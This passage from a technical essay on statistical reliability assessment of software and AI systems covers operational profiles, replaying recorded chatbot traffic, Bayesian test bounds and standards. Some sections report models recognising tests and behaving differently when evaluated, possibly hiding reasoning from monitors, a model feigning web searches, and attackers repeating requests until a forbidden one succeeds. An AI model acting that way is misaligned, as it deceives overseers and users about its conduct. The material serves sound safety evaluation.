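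Categories from one population can also miss common uses in another. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, first applied OpenAI's 24 fixed categories, then used software to group each country's conversations without them. The second step revealed several common uses, including translation, health, religious questions and earning money online, that the 24 categories had merged into general ones. An assessor who relied on the fixed categories would have no reason to test religious questions separately.

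The right category may depend on who is asking. A question about a rash could be coursework for a medical student and a personal worry for someone else. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a language model writes a short description of each user from all of that person's conversations before a classifier sorts the conversations.

Assessors can partly answer this objection by testing whether a finer division changes the result. If editing and drafting have similar failure probabilities, for example, writing can remain one category. Otherwise, the assessor should split it and measure each part's share of use. But each division leaves fewer tests per category, and no amount of dividing ensures that the list of categories is complete.

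### Requests of a kind nobody has seen

The assessor can estimate how much of future use her list will miss. Suppose that a log of 100,000 requests contains 2,000 task types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next request belongs to an unseen type is

(number of types seen once) / (number of requests) = 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%

This is because, if we remove one request from the log at random, the chance that its type appears nowhere else in the log is exactly 2%. The next request is in nearly the same position as the one we removed, so the chance that its type is new should also be about 2%. With this many independent requests, random variation would typically shift the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

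This share limits what tests on known types can prove. Suppose the assessor shows with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 0.1% of requests of the types in the log. If she assumes nothing about the other types, she must allow for failure on all of them, and her bound on the overall failure probability becomes

0.98 × 0.1% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

More tests on known types could reduce only the first term. If she could justify a limit of 10% on the failure probability for unseen types, the bound would fall to about 0.3%.

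The unseen share depends on how finely she describes the requests. The table gives invented figures for three descriptions of the same log.

| Description of the requests | Types seen once | Estimated share of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| 24 broad categories | 0 | 0% |
| Detailed task types | 2,000 | 2% |
| Exact wording | 90,000 | 90% |

Broad categories make an operational profile look complete because they group different tasks together. Listing requests by their exact wording avoids this, but almost every future request would then be missing from the profile. To set a useful bound on reliability, an assessor needs categories narrow enough that the requests in each carry similar risk, but broad enough that she has already seen requests from nearly every category. Such categories may not exist for a general-purpose model.

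She can avoid the problem for current use by sampling fresh requests as they arrive. About 60 of 3,000 fresh requests would be of types missing from the log, so the sample covers those types in proportion without needing a list. The 2% limit therefore applies to a profile written as a list of known tasks, not to random sampling of live use. But neither the estimate nor a fresh sample covers uses that don't exist yet, such as those that emerge after a provider lets a model read email.

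### Replaying recorded traffic

A provider can use a sample of its records to test a new model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They picked user messages at random and kept each conversation up to that point. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they graded real replies in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour before and after.

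For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had revised the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Over 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one release to the next, replay predicted the direction 84% of the time.

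OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods covered, replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes, while the difficult prompts predicted seven. The difficult prompts are also poor at predicting how often unsafe replies occur in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the difficult prompts about violence, but to about 14 in 100,000 in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, it gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts, but about 11 in 100,000 in real use.

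Replay did less well against the simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, largely because many rates barely changed. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, which is where a forecast is most useful.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic, which removed any difference between old and new requests. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay system and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would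 have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is the best published evidence that a profile of general use can last from one release to the next. It covers similar models released a few months apart, and the records excluded business accounts, attached files and access through other companies' software. Misbehaviour rates also varied over time within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent traffic might give better forecasts.

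Replay has little chance of finding very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. The study also did not measure ordinary mistakes. A grader can look for 20 defined kinds of misbehaviour, but estimating an overall failure probability requires a definition of failure for every kind of request. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that code can fail a set of tests, a legal analysis needs an expert's judgement, and the quality of an email depends partly on its author's taste.

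Outside assessors seldom have a provider's records, but public records can help. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

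An agent's recorded tasks are harder to replay because its actions change things outside the conversation. Zhao notes that an agent's profile must also cover the state of its environment, its tools and permissions, and when people intervene. An unreleased agent cannot safely repeat recorded tasks on live systems because it might delete real files.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using records of about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. OpenAI could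 provide all of these for its own staff, but few outside assessors could for a customer's systems.

### When users respond to the new model

People learn what a model can do and change their requests accordingly. Write P for the old profile, P′ for the new one, and F and F′ for the failure probabilities of the old and new models on request x. The change in the overall failure probability has two parts:

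p′ − p = Σ P(x) · [F′(x) − F(x)] + Σ [P′(x) − P(x)] · F′(x)

Replaying old requests measures the effect of the new model on those requests, but the effect of new requests appears only after release. For example, users might bring harder tasks to a better model.

| | Old model | Replay of the new model | New model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard requests | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Failures on hard requests | 20% | 10% | 10% |
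| Failures on easy requests | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall failure probability | 1.95% | 0.98% | 2.88% |

The new model fails half as often on both kinds of request, and replay measures that improvement. But users see failures about one and a half times as often as before because they now make more difficult requests. The replay shows a buyer whether the model is better, and the last column shows how many failures her staff will meet.

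OpenAI's results suggest that this effect was modest for the GPT-5 releases, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by first releasing such a model to a small random group and sampling that group's requests. These early requests may still differ from the requests people make after months of learning what the model can do. Zhao proposes giving each profile a date and a list of changes that would trigger an update, and judging the profile by how well it predicts later outcomes.

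### Attackers do not follow a profile

A low average failure probability does not protect against attackers, who choose their requests and can keep trying. Suppose one kind of forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If she publishes the wording that worked, others can succeed on their first attempt.

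Including attackers in the profile does not solve this. If attackers send 0.1% of requests and every one succeeds, the overall failure probability rises by only 0.1 percentage points, however serious the consequences. The real attacks in recorded traffic were designed for earlier models and defences.

Zhao therefore recommends a separate security claim, supported by tests in which skilled people try to defeat the defences and by worst-case reasoning about what they could do. The failure probability under the profile is still useful for users who are not trying to attack the model. A company could reasonably accept a model as reliable for its staff but refuse to offer it to the public.

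### Models that recognise tests

All the estimates so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, public or private, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file named "solution.py".

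A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model also classified this reasoning as having influenced GPT-5.2's behaviour more often in the alignment tests than in real conversations.

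Suppose that a model fails on 1% of the requests it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test requests correctly, the measured failure probability is 0.11%. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, the failure probability in use is 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. More tests of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.11% but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.96%.

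Replay largely overcomes this objection for chat services, because the requests are real. In replay, all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. A future model could still detect small differences between the replay system and the live service, or hide its reasoning from the monitor. Sampling from live use avoids the first problem but is possible only after release.

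### Narrower claims about use

If an assessor doubts that one profile can represent all use, they can make a narrower claim or allow for several profiles. The table compares four ways to do this for a hypothetical model that fails on 1% of writing requests, 3% of information requests and 8% of coding requests.

| Approach | What the assessor assumes about use | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
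| One profile for a user group | 50% writing, 40% information, 10% coding | 2.5% |
| A set of plausible profiles | 40–60% writing, 30–50% information, 5–15% coding | 2.05% to 2.95% |
| Worst case over all mixes | Any mix of the three | up to 8% |
| Restricted use | Any mix of writing and information, with no coding | up to 3% |

If the limit is 3%, every approach except taking the worst case over all mixes would support acceptance. These figures treat the three failure probabilities as known. An assessor estimating them from test results would use their upper bounds.

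Zhao argues for the first approach, a separate profile for each user group or application. It gives the most precise answer, and a company can often measure its own employees' requests. For small groups with few records, Zhao suggests borrowing information from similar groups, much as HIP-LLM links subdomains. But a group's average may not apply to every member. In the example, someone who only writes code would see an 8% failure rate, although the group's average is 2.5%. Group profiles also need regular updates, since ChatGPT's shift away from work came mostly from existing users changing how they used it.

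When the shares are uncertain, the assessor can state a range for each and report the highest failure probability that any permitted mix produces. Here that is 2.95%, which occurs when coding has the largest share the ranges allow. The ranges need evidence, such as how much the shares varied over the past year. If she guesses them, the result will look cautious without being so. The method also assumes that the list of categories is complete, so she must still add any share of unseen requests to the reported figure.

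An upper bound that holds for every possible mix of categories needs no usage records, because the overall failure probability cannot exceed that of the worst category. To show with 95% confidence that this bound is below 1%, the tester needs 299 tests without a failure in each category. With 24 categories, she needs 7,176 tests, compared with 299 if she knew the mix. She must still sample realistically within each category. If she took the worst case over individual requests instead, a single request that always fails would raise the bound to 100%.

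The fourth approach limits what people may do with the model. The billing-support chatbot, for example, cannot change an account. Such limits make the profile easier to write and rule out some of the most harmful failures, but they work only if the service enforces them. If 5% of requests are out of scope and a filter stops 95% of those, 0.25% of all requests still reach the model from outside the tested range, and these could all fail. The filter will also turn away some legitimate requests, which count as failures for the customers who made them.

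The resulting claim applies to the restricted service, not to the model inside it. A supplier that sells the same model for a hundred services would need a separate claim for each. It could reuse test results for categories that several services share if the requests in each category are alike across those services and the rest of the configuration does not change how the model handles them.

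## Choosing and combining the two methods for a certification decision

A certifier accepts or rejects one version of a system for one stated use. Her choice of method depends mainly on whether that version is already in use and how long it will stay unchanged. The table compares sampling with the two ways of using failure records.

| | Sampling from a profile | Counting failures of a frozen version in use | Fitting a growth model |
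|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Failure probability per demand | Failure rate per mile, hour or demand | How the failure rate changes as developers make repairs |
| Data needed | Random test demands with judged outcomes | Exposure, and all failures or an audited sample | Failures and exposure over many repairs |
| Main assumptions | Tests match use, demands are independent, and the oracle is accurate | Version and use stay the same, and someone records the failures | Repairs lower the rate in a regular way, and testing resembles use |
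| Typical failure | The profile has too few demands of a risky kind | Users don't report failures, or an update changes the rate | An update breaks what used to work |
| How it shows | More failures in use than the tests predicted | Audits find unreported failures, or weekly rates vary too much | Failures arrive sooner than the curve predicts |

Most of these warning signs appear only in a second set of data. An assessor who samples before release but never audits the live service won't learn whether her profile was wrong. Tian (2002) notes that developers of conventional software often use random sampling to assess a product at release or another milestone. Failure records then show whether that assessment was right.

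### Rules for four kinds of system

To certify a frozen image classifier before release, the assessor should draw random images from the place of use and accept the classifier if the 95% upper bound on its error probability is below the limit. She should fix the number of images and the permitted number of errors in advance. For a limit of 1%, she could require 299 images with no errors or 773 with at most three. A classifier that is wrong 0.3% of the time has a 41% chance of passing the shorter test and an 80% chance of passing the longer one. The reference labels must also have an error rate well below 1%. A growth model does not apply here because nobody repairs the classifier during the test.

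A deployed vehicle fleet already drives many miles, so its operator should count failures per mile separately for each software version. Suppose a fleet drives 65 million miles a year and each version lasts two months. Human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries over the 10.8 million miles driven by one version. Three or fewer would therefore support the claim that the version's injury rate is lower than that of human drivers, if the roads and reporting are comparable. Those miles are only 4% of what a claim about deaths needs, so that claim must also rest on other evidence, such as simulation and the design of the safety systems. Each claim should name the car's operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. Zhao adds that the assessor needs the probability of each situation within that domain, as well as a list of them.

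A model that its developer retrains every month needs a fresh sample for each version. If the failure limit is 1 in 1,000 and an expert takes five minutes to judge each conversation, the judging takes about 250 hours a month. A company that cannot provide that much expert time can retrain less often, accept a higher limit or justify carrying over some of the old version's evidence.

Automatic monitoring can help decide when to pay for human labels between releases. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Guerriero and colleagues labelled 500 images whenever an automatic checker estimated that accuracy was below 80%, or more than five percentage points below the pre-release figure. After they swapped the labels of two digits, one checker triggered labelling in the same round, and retraining on the new labels raised accuracy from 70% to 89% within three rounds. The other checker never triggered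 labelling, and accuracy stayed near 70% for all five remaining rounds. A company should therefore also label a random sample at fixed intervals, regardless of the monitor's output.

A company that uses a general-purpose model through another firm's interface may be unable to freeze the model or see when it changes. Zhao cites a study that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only a few months apart. The company should certify its own restricted service, using requests from its own logs, and set an expiry date for the certification. It should also ask the provider for a fixed version, rerun a set of standard prompts to detect unannounced changes, and audit a random sample of live conversations. The provider can help by publishing failure probabilities for separate categories of request, which each customer can weight by how often it makes requests in each category.

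### Whether a growth trend can certify the current version

A growth trend is useful for guiding development, but certifiers should not use it to approve the current version. Suppose a chatbot has improved with each of twelve monthly updates, and a fitted curve puts the next version below the permitted failure probability. A certifier who relies on that figure must assume that the latest update did not make the chatbot less reliable.

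Twelve good updates are weak support for that assumption. If she starts by treating every possible share of harmful updates as equally likely and assumes the updates are independent, the chance that the next one is harmful is still 1 in 14, or 7%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates are harmful, she would need 59 harmless updates in a row, which would take almost five years. The developer would also have to test each of those 59 versions well enough to know that it was no worse than the last, which is the testing that the trend was supposed to replace.

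Ignoring a year of steady improvement would waste information, but the trend from a growth model only justifies setting a prior, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. The assessor then updates that prior with tests of the current version.

Developers can accept more risk of error when they plan their work. They can use the trend in failures to judge whether another round of retraining is likely to be worthwhile, or when a version may be ready for a certification test. If failures are well above the trend curve, they have a reason to delay the release.

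### Combining tests with audited use

Suppose that a frozen chatbot passes all 3,000 test conversations sampled from its profile. The company releases it, and reviewers who audit 10,000 random live conversations find two failures. If the version, profile and oracle were the same in both, the assessor can add the results. With a uniform prior, the updated beta distribution has

a = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

b = 1 + 3,000 + 9,998 = 12,999

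After the tests and the audit, the mean estimate of the failure probability is 3/13,002, or about 0.023%, and there is a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.048%. After the tests alone, the mean was 0.033% and the bound was 0.10%. The audit roughly halved the bound even though it found two failures.

Before adding the results, she should check that they are consistent. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the probability of k or more failures in m further demands is approximately

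[m / (m + 3,001)]^k

With m = 10,000, the chance of two or more failures is 59%, so two are unsurprising, but the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.5%. She can get the 0.5% figure without a prior. If 20 failures fell at random among 13,000 equally risky conversations, the chance that none would be among the 3,000 tests is about (10/13)^20, or 0.5%.

Twenty failures in the audit would therefore be a sign that the profile, oracle or version differed between the tests and use. Combining the test and audit results anyway could lead to the wrong decision. The combined data would give an upper bound of 0.22%, but the audit alone would give 0.29%. With a limit of 0.25%, the chatbot would pass only because of tests that no longer seemed to represent its use.

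To find the cause, the assessor can rerun the 20 failed conversations on the version she tested, several times each if its replies are random. If that version handles them correctly, the live system probably has different weights or settings. If it fails but the test oracle marks its answers as correct, the test oracle differs from the one used on the live system. If the test oracle also marks them as wrong, the test profile probably contained too few conversations of that kind.

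Passing this check is only weak evidence that the tests matched use. Even 11 failures in the audit would have passed the check at the 5% level, although 11 in 10,000 is slightly above the 0.10% bound from the tests. Also, if the oracle missed the same kinds of failures in both settings, the two results could agree but both be too low.

### Using input types and time in one model

An assessor with a long test record can look for differences between kinds of input and changes over time in the same analysis. Tian (1995), in *Integrating time domain and input domain analyses of software reliability*, used a decision tree to do this for several large commercial programs at IBM's Toronto laboratory. Tian and Palma (1998), in *Analyzing and improving reliability*, used the same approach to study five large systems.

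Each run is one data point, consisting of its outcome, its input type and when it took place. An algorithm splits the runs into two groups by the input type or cut-off time that best separates high failure rates from low ones, then splits each group again in the same way. Tian (2006) explains in *Software Reliability and Safety* that Nelson's model gives the reliability of each final group, while a growth model gives the overall reliability as the product nears release.

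In an invented example, a chatbot fails in 100 of 4,000 test conversations over eight weeks.

| Group found by the tree | Conversations | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-change disputes, weeks 1–4 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Plan-change disputes, weeks 5–8 | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| All other conversations | 3,600 | 40 | 1.1% |

The overall failure rate rises only from 2% in the first four weeks to 3% in the last four, because the other conversations improve slightly. Grouping by topic alone would give 15% for plan-change disputes, which is wrong for both periods. Developers can use the tree to focus on plan-change disputes and on whatever changed around week 5, perhaps a new policy document.

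The algorithm searches many possible divisions and keeps those with the largest differences, so some of those differences will be due to chance. The assessor should therefore use the tree to choose strata and then estimate their failure probabilities from fresh conversations. The published applications also involved conventional software, and the claim that the method was effective comes from Tian's own papers.

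### Moving a bound to a new profile

Sometimes the software stays the same but a new group of people starts to use it. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop shows how to adjust a conventional program's failure bound without waiting for failures among the new users.

He starts from the worst case for a single fault. If a fault causes failure with probability λ on each test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is

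λ(1 − λ)^T

If a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each test, it remains after T tests with probability (1 − λ)^T, so it adds at most λ(1 − λ)^T to the expected failure probability. Testers would probably have found a fault with a large λ already, and one with a small λ seldom causes a failure. The product λ(1 − λ)^T is greatest when λ is 1/(T + 1), and it is always less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the expected failure probability is therefore below N/(eT), which is 0.044% for 12 faults and 10,000 tests. This bound assumes that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure and that the repair does not affect the other faults.

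To adjust the bound, Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one block of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that block runs. He also assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. If block j has Lⱼ of the program's L lines, and runs qⱼ times per test and q′ⱼ times per demand in the new use, the bound is multiplied by

S = Σ (Lⱼ/L) · (q′ⱼ/qⱼ)

Suppose a program has three blocks of equal length. The first always runs and then leads to one of the other two. If 99% of tests took one branch but new users take each branch equally often, S is (1 + 0.505 + 50)/3, or 17.2. If the tests were split evenly between the branches but 99% of new runs take one of them, S is (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3, or exactly 1. Testing rarely used code more heavily therefore makes the bound less sensitive to later changes in use.

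Bishop tried the method on a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. S ranged from 0.90 to 346, depending on the input distributions for testing and for use. The highest value came when tests concentrated on mid-range sensor readings and later use concentrated on extreme ones. It would raise the 0.044% bound to 15%. In the profile changes he simulated, the failure probability stayed below the adjusted bound. But S is an average over where the faults might be, so the true increase could be larger if the faults are in code that the new users run much more often.

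This formula is little help with a neural network, which runs largely the same code for every input. The assessor can instead compare how often each stratum of demands occurs in the tests and in the new use. If r is the largest ratio of a stratum's share in the new use to its share in the tests, and the demands within each stratum are alike in both, then

p′ ≤ r · p

where p and p′ are the failure probabilities under the test profile and in the new use. For example, if plan-change disputes rise from 1.8% to 9% of conversations, r is 5, and an upper bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The more general profile-error bound would add the whole shift of 7.2 percentage points and give 7.3%. The ratio gives no limit for a kind of conversation that was missing from the tests, because its share there was zero.

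### Carrying evidence to a replacement

Regulators sometimes accept a new system because it is no worse than an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device through a simpler process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that changes leave the system at least as safe as before.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much such a comparison can contribute. The assessor states her confidence, 1 − α, that the old system's failure probability is no higher than p_A, and her confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the new system's expected failure probability before any tests could be as high as

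1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

if c is greater than α.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot passed 2,994 tests, which with a uniform prior gives 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.1%. The company's record of twelve good updates gives 13/14, or 93%, confidence that the new version is no worse. The formula then gives an expected failure probability of up to 12%, nearly all from the chance that one of these beliefs is wrong. If the new version passes 500 tests, the worst-case expected value falls to 0.11%. If the company started from a uniform prior and used no evidence from the old version, it would need about 900 tests without a failure to reach the same value.

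No number of further tests can bring the worst case below 0.1%, because the two beliefs allow for an old version with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% and a new version that is no better. To get below that level, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old version. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, she is 99% confident that the old version's failure probability is at most 0.1% and 90% confident in the new version. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the worst case is still 0.1%. If she is also 50% confident that the old version is perfect, the worst case falls to 0.0037%. An engineer might be able to justify that belief for a simple reactor-protection system, but not for a chatbot that has already failed.

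Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be too optimistic to use the whole probability distribution for the old system as the prior for a replacement, even when the replacement is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's distribution has a mean of 0.1%. After 10,000 tests of the replacement without a failure, this prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.0083%, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 0.0138%. The prior can be too optimistic because an improvement may turn a very bad system, which tests would quickly rule out, into a moderately bad one that can pass many tests.

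The value of c is hard to justify, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case where anyone has given it a number. For bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious choice because fixes help more often than they harm. In the chatbot example, this would raise the worst case after 500 clean tests from 0.11% to 0.16%. But retraining can affect every input, so even 0.5 needs support from the record of earlier updates.

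An independent safety monitor gives better grounds for confidence than retraining. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider a monitor that can trigger the safe action when the original system does not. If it works as intended, the new system can fail dangerously only on demands where the old one would have failed too, whatever the operational profile. Some doubt remains because the monitor can introduce a design fault of its own. The argument covers only dangerous failures, and the monitor may cause more unnecessary stops.

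Salako and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tests that are deliberately harder than use. If the tester raises the share of the kinds of demand on which the software fails most often, and keeps the demands within each kind realistic, the software should be at least as likely to fail in the tests as in use. The uncorrected test result is then a cautious estimate, but only if the tester has identified the harder kinds correctly.

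The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that people believe is no more demanding. This belief can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

### Changes that void a claim

Pan and colleagues advise developers to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Zhao recommends naming these changes and a review date in the claim. But some changes leave at least some of the existing evidence valid.

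| What changes | What remains usable |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompts, retrieved documents, tools, filters or routing | At most a prior, if there are grounds to think the new version is no worse |
| The mix of requests or users | Results for each stratum, weighted by the new shares, if the requests within it are alike |
| The kinds of request or the permissions | Results for the earlier kinds of request, if the system handles them as before |
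| The definition of failure or the oracle | The stored outputs, which reviewers can judge again |
| The failure rate in use, without a known cause | Nothing for current use until the assessor finds the cause |

Retesting only the affected parts works when developers can tell which parts those are. If a company replaces its policy document on late fees and its logs show which conversations used that document, it could retest those conversations and keep the other results. After it retrains the model, it can't tell which conversations are affected, so it should sample the whole profile again.

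A claim should also lapse on its review date even if nobody has noticed a change. The assessor can renew it without starting from zero if the version is still frozen and a fresh audit agrees with the earlier results.

### What standards and laws require

Of the main documents that apply to learned systems, only IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical failure targets. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare an accuracy figure. The other documents let the developer or assessor choose the measures and limits.

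The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets its targets according to how often a safety function has to act. If that is no more than once a year, the function is in low-demand mode, and the target is an average probability of dangerous failure on demand. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The strictest of the standard's four safety integrity levels requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 or a rate below 1 in 100 million per hour. Demonstrating these by testing with 95% confidence would take 29,956 demands or about 300 million hours with no failures.

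However, IEC 61508 does not require developers to measure software's failure probability this way. Its calculations mainly cover random hardware failures. For software faults, it prescribes development and checking techniques for each safety integrity level. Statistical testing is one of those techniques, and an informative annex explains the calculations. Software can therefore be certified under the standard without anyone having tested it on tens of thousands of realistic demands.

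The standard also restricts evidence from earlier use to an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues. They consider this too severe, because a small change makes earlier experience less relevant but rarely worthless. For a retrained model, however, the strict rule seems the better starting point, since a small change to the training data can alter behaviour on any input. An exception would need evidence like that in Littlewood and colleagues' method, with a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

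ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, describes risks, desirable properties and possible methods. Technical reports of this kind contain no requirements, so this one does not oblige a developer to make a numerical claim.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators and monitor them while the product is in use. These indicators may include failure rates, but the standard does not set a rate that every vehicle must meet. A developer could use sampled tests, road data and conservative Bayesian inference in the same safety case if it justifies each one.

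Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, suppliers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. The article does not set a minimum accuracy or require an operational profile or an upper bound on the failure probability. A supplier could therefore declare an accuracy of 98%, and a particular customer could learn little from it about how often the system will fail for them. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

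The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft evaluation method, TEVV-Athlon, in 2026. Pan and colleagues describe its four stages: set the objectives, build an evaluation for the context of use, measure, and question the evidence. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the draft does not require anyone to state a failure probability. An assessor who wants to state one could define the claim in the first stage, choose the profile and oracle in the second, count failures in the third, and compare tests with use in the fourth.
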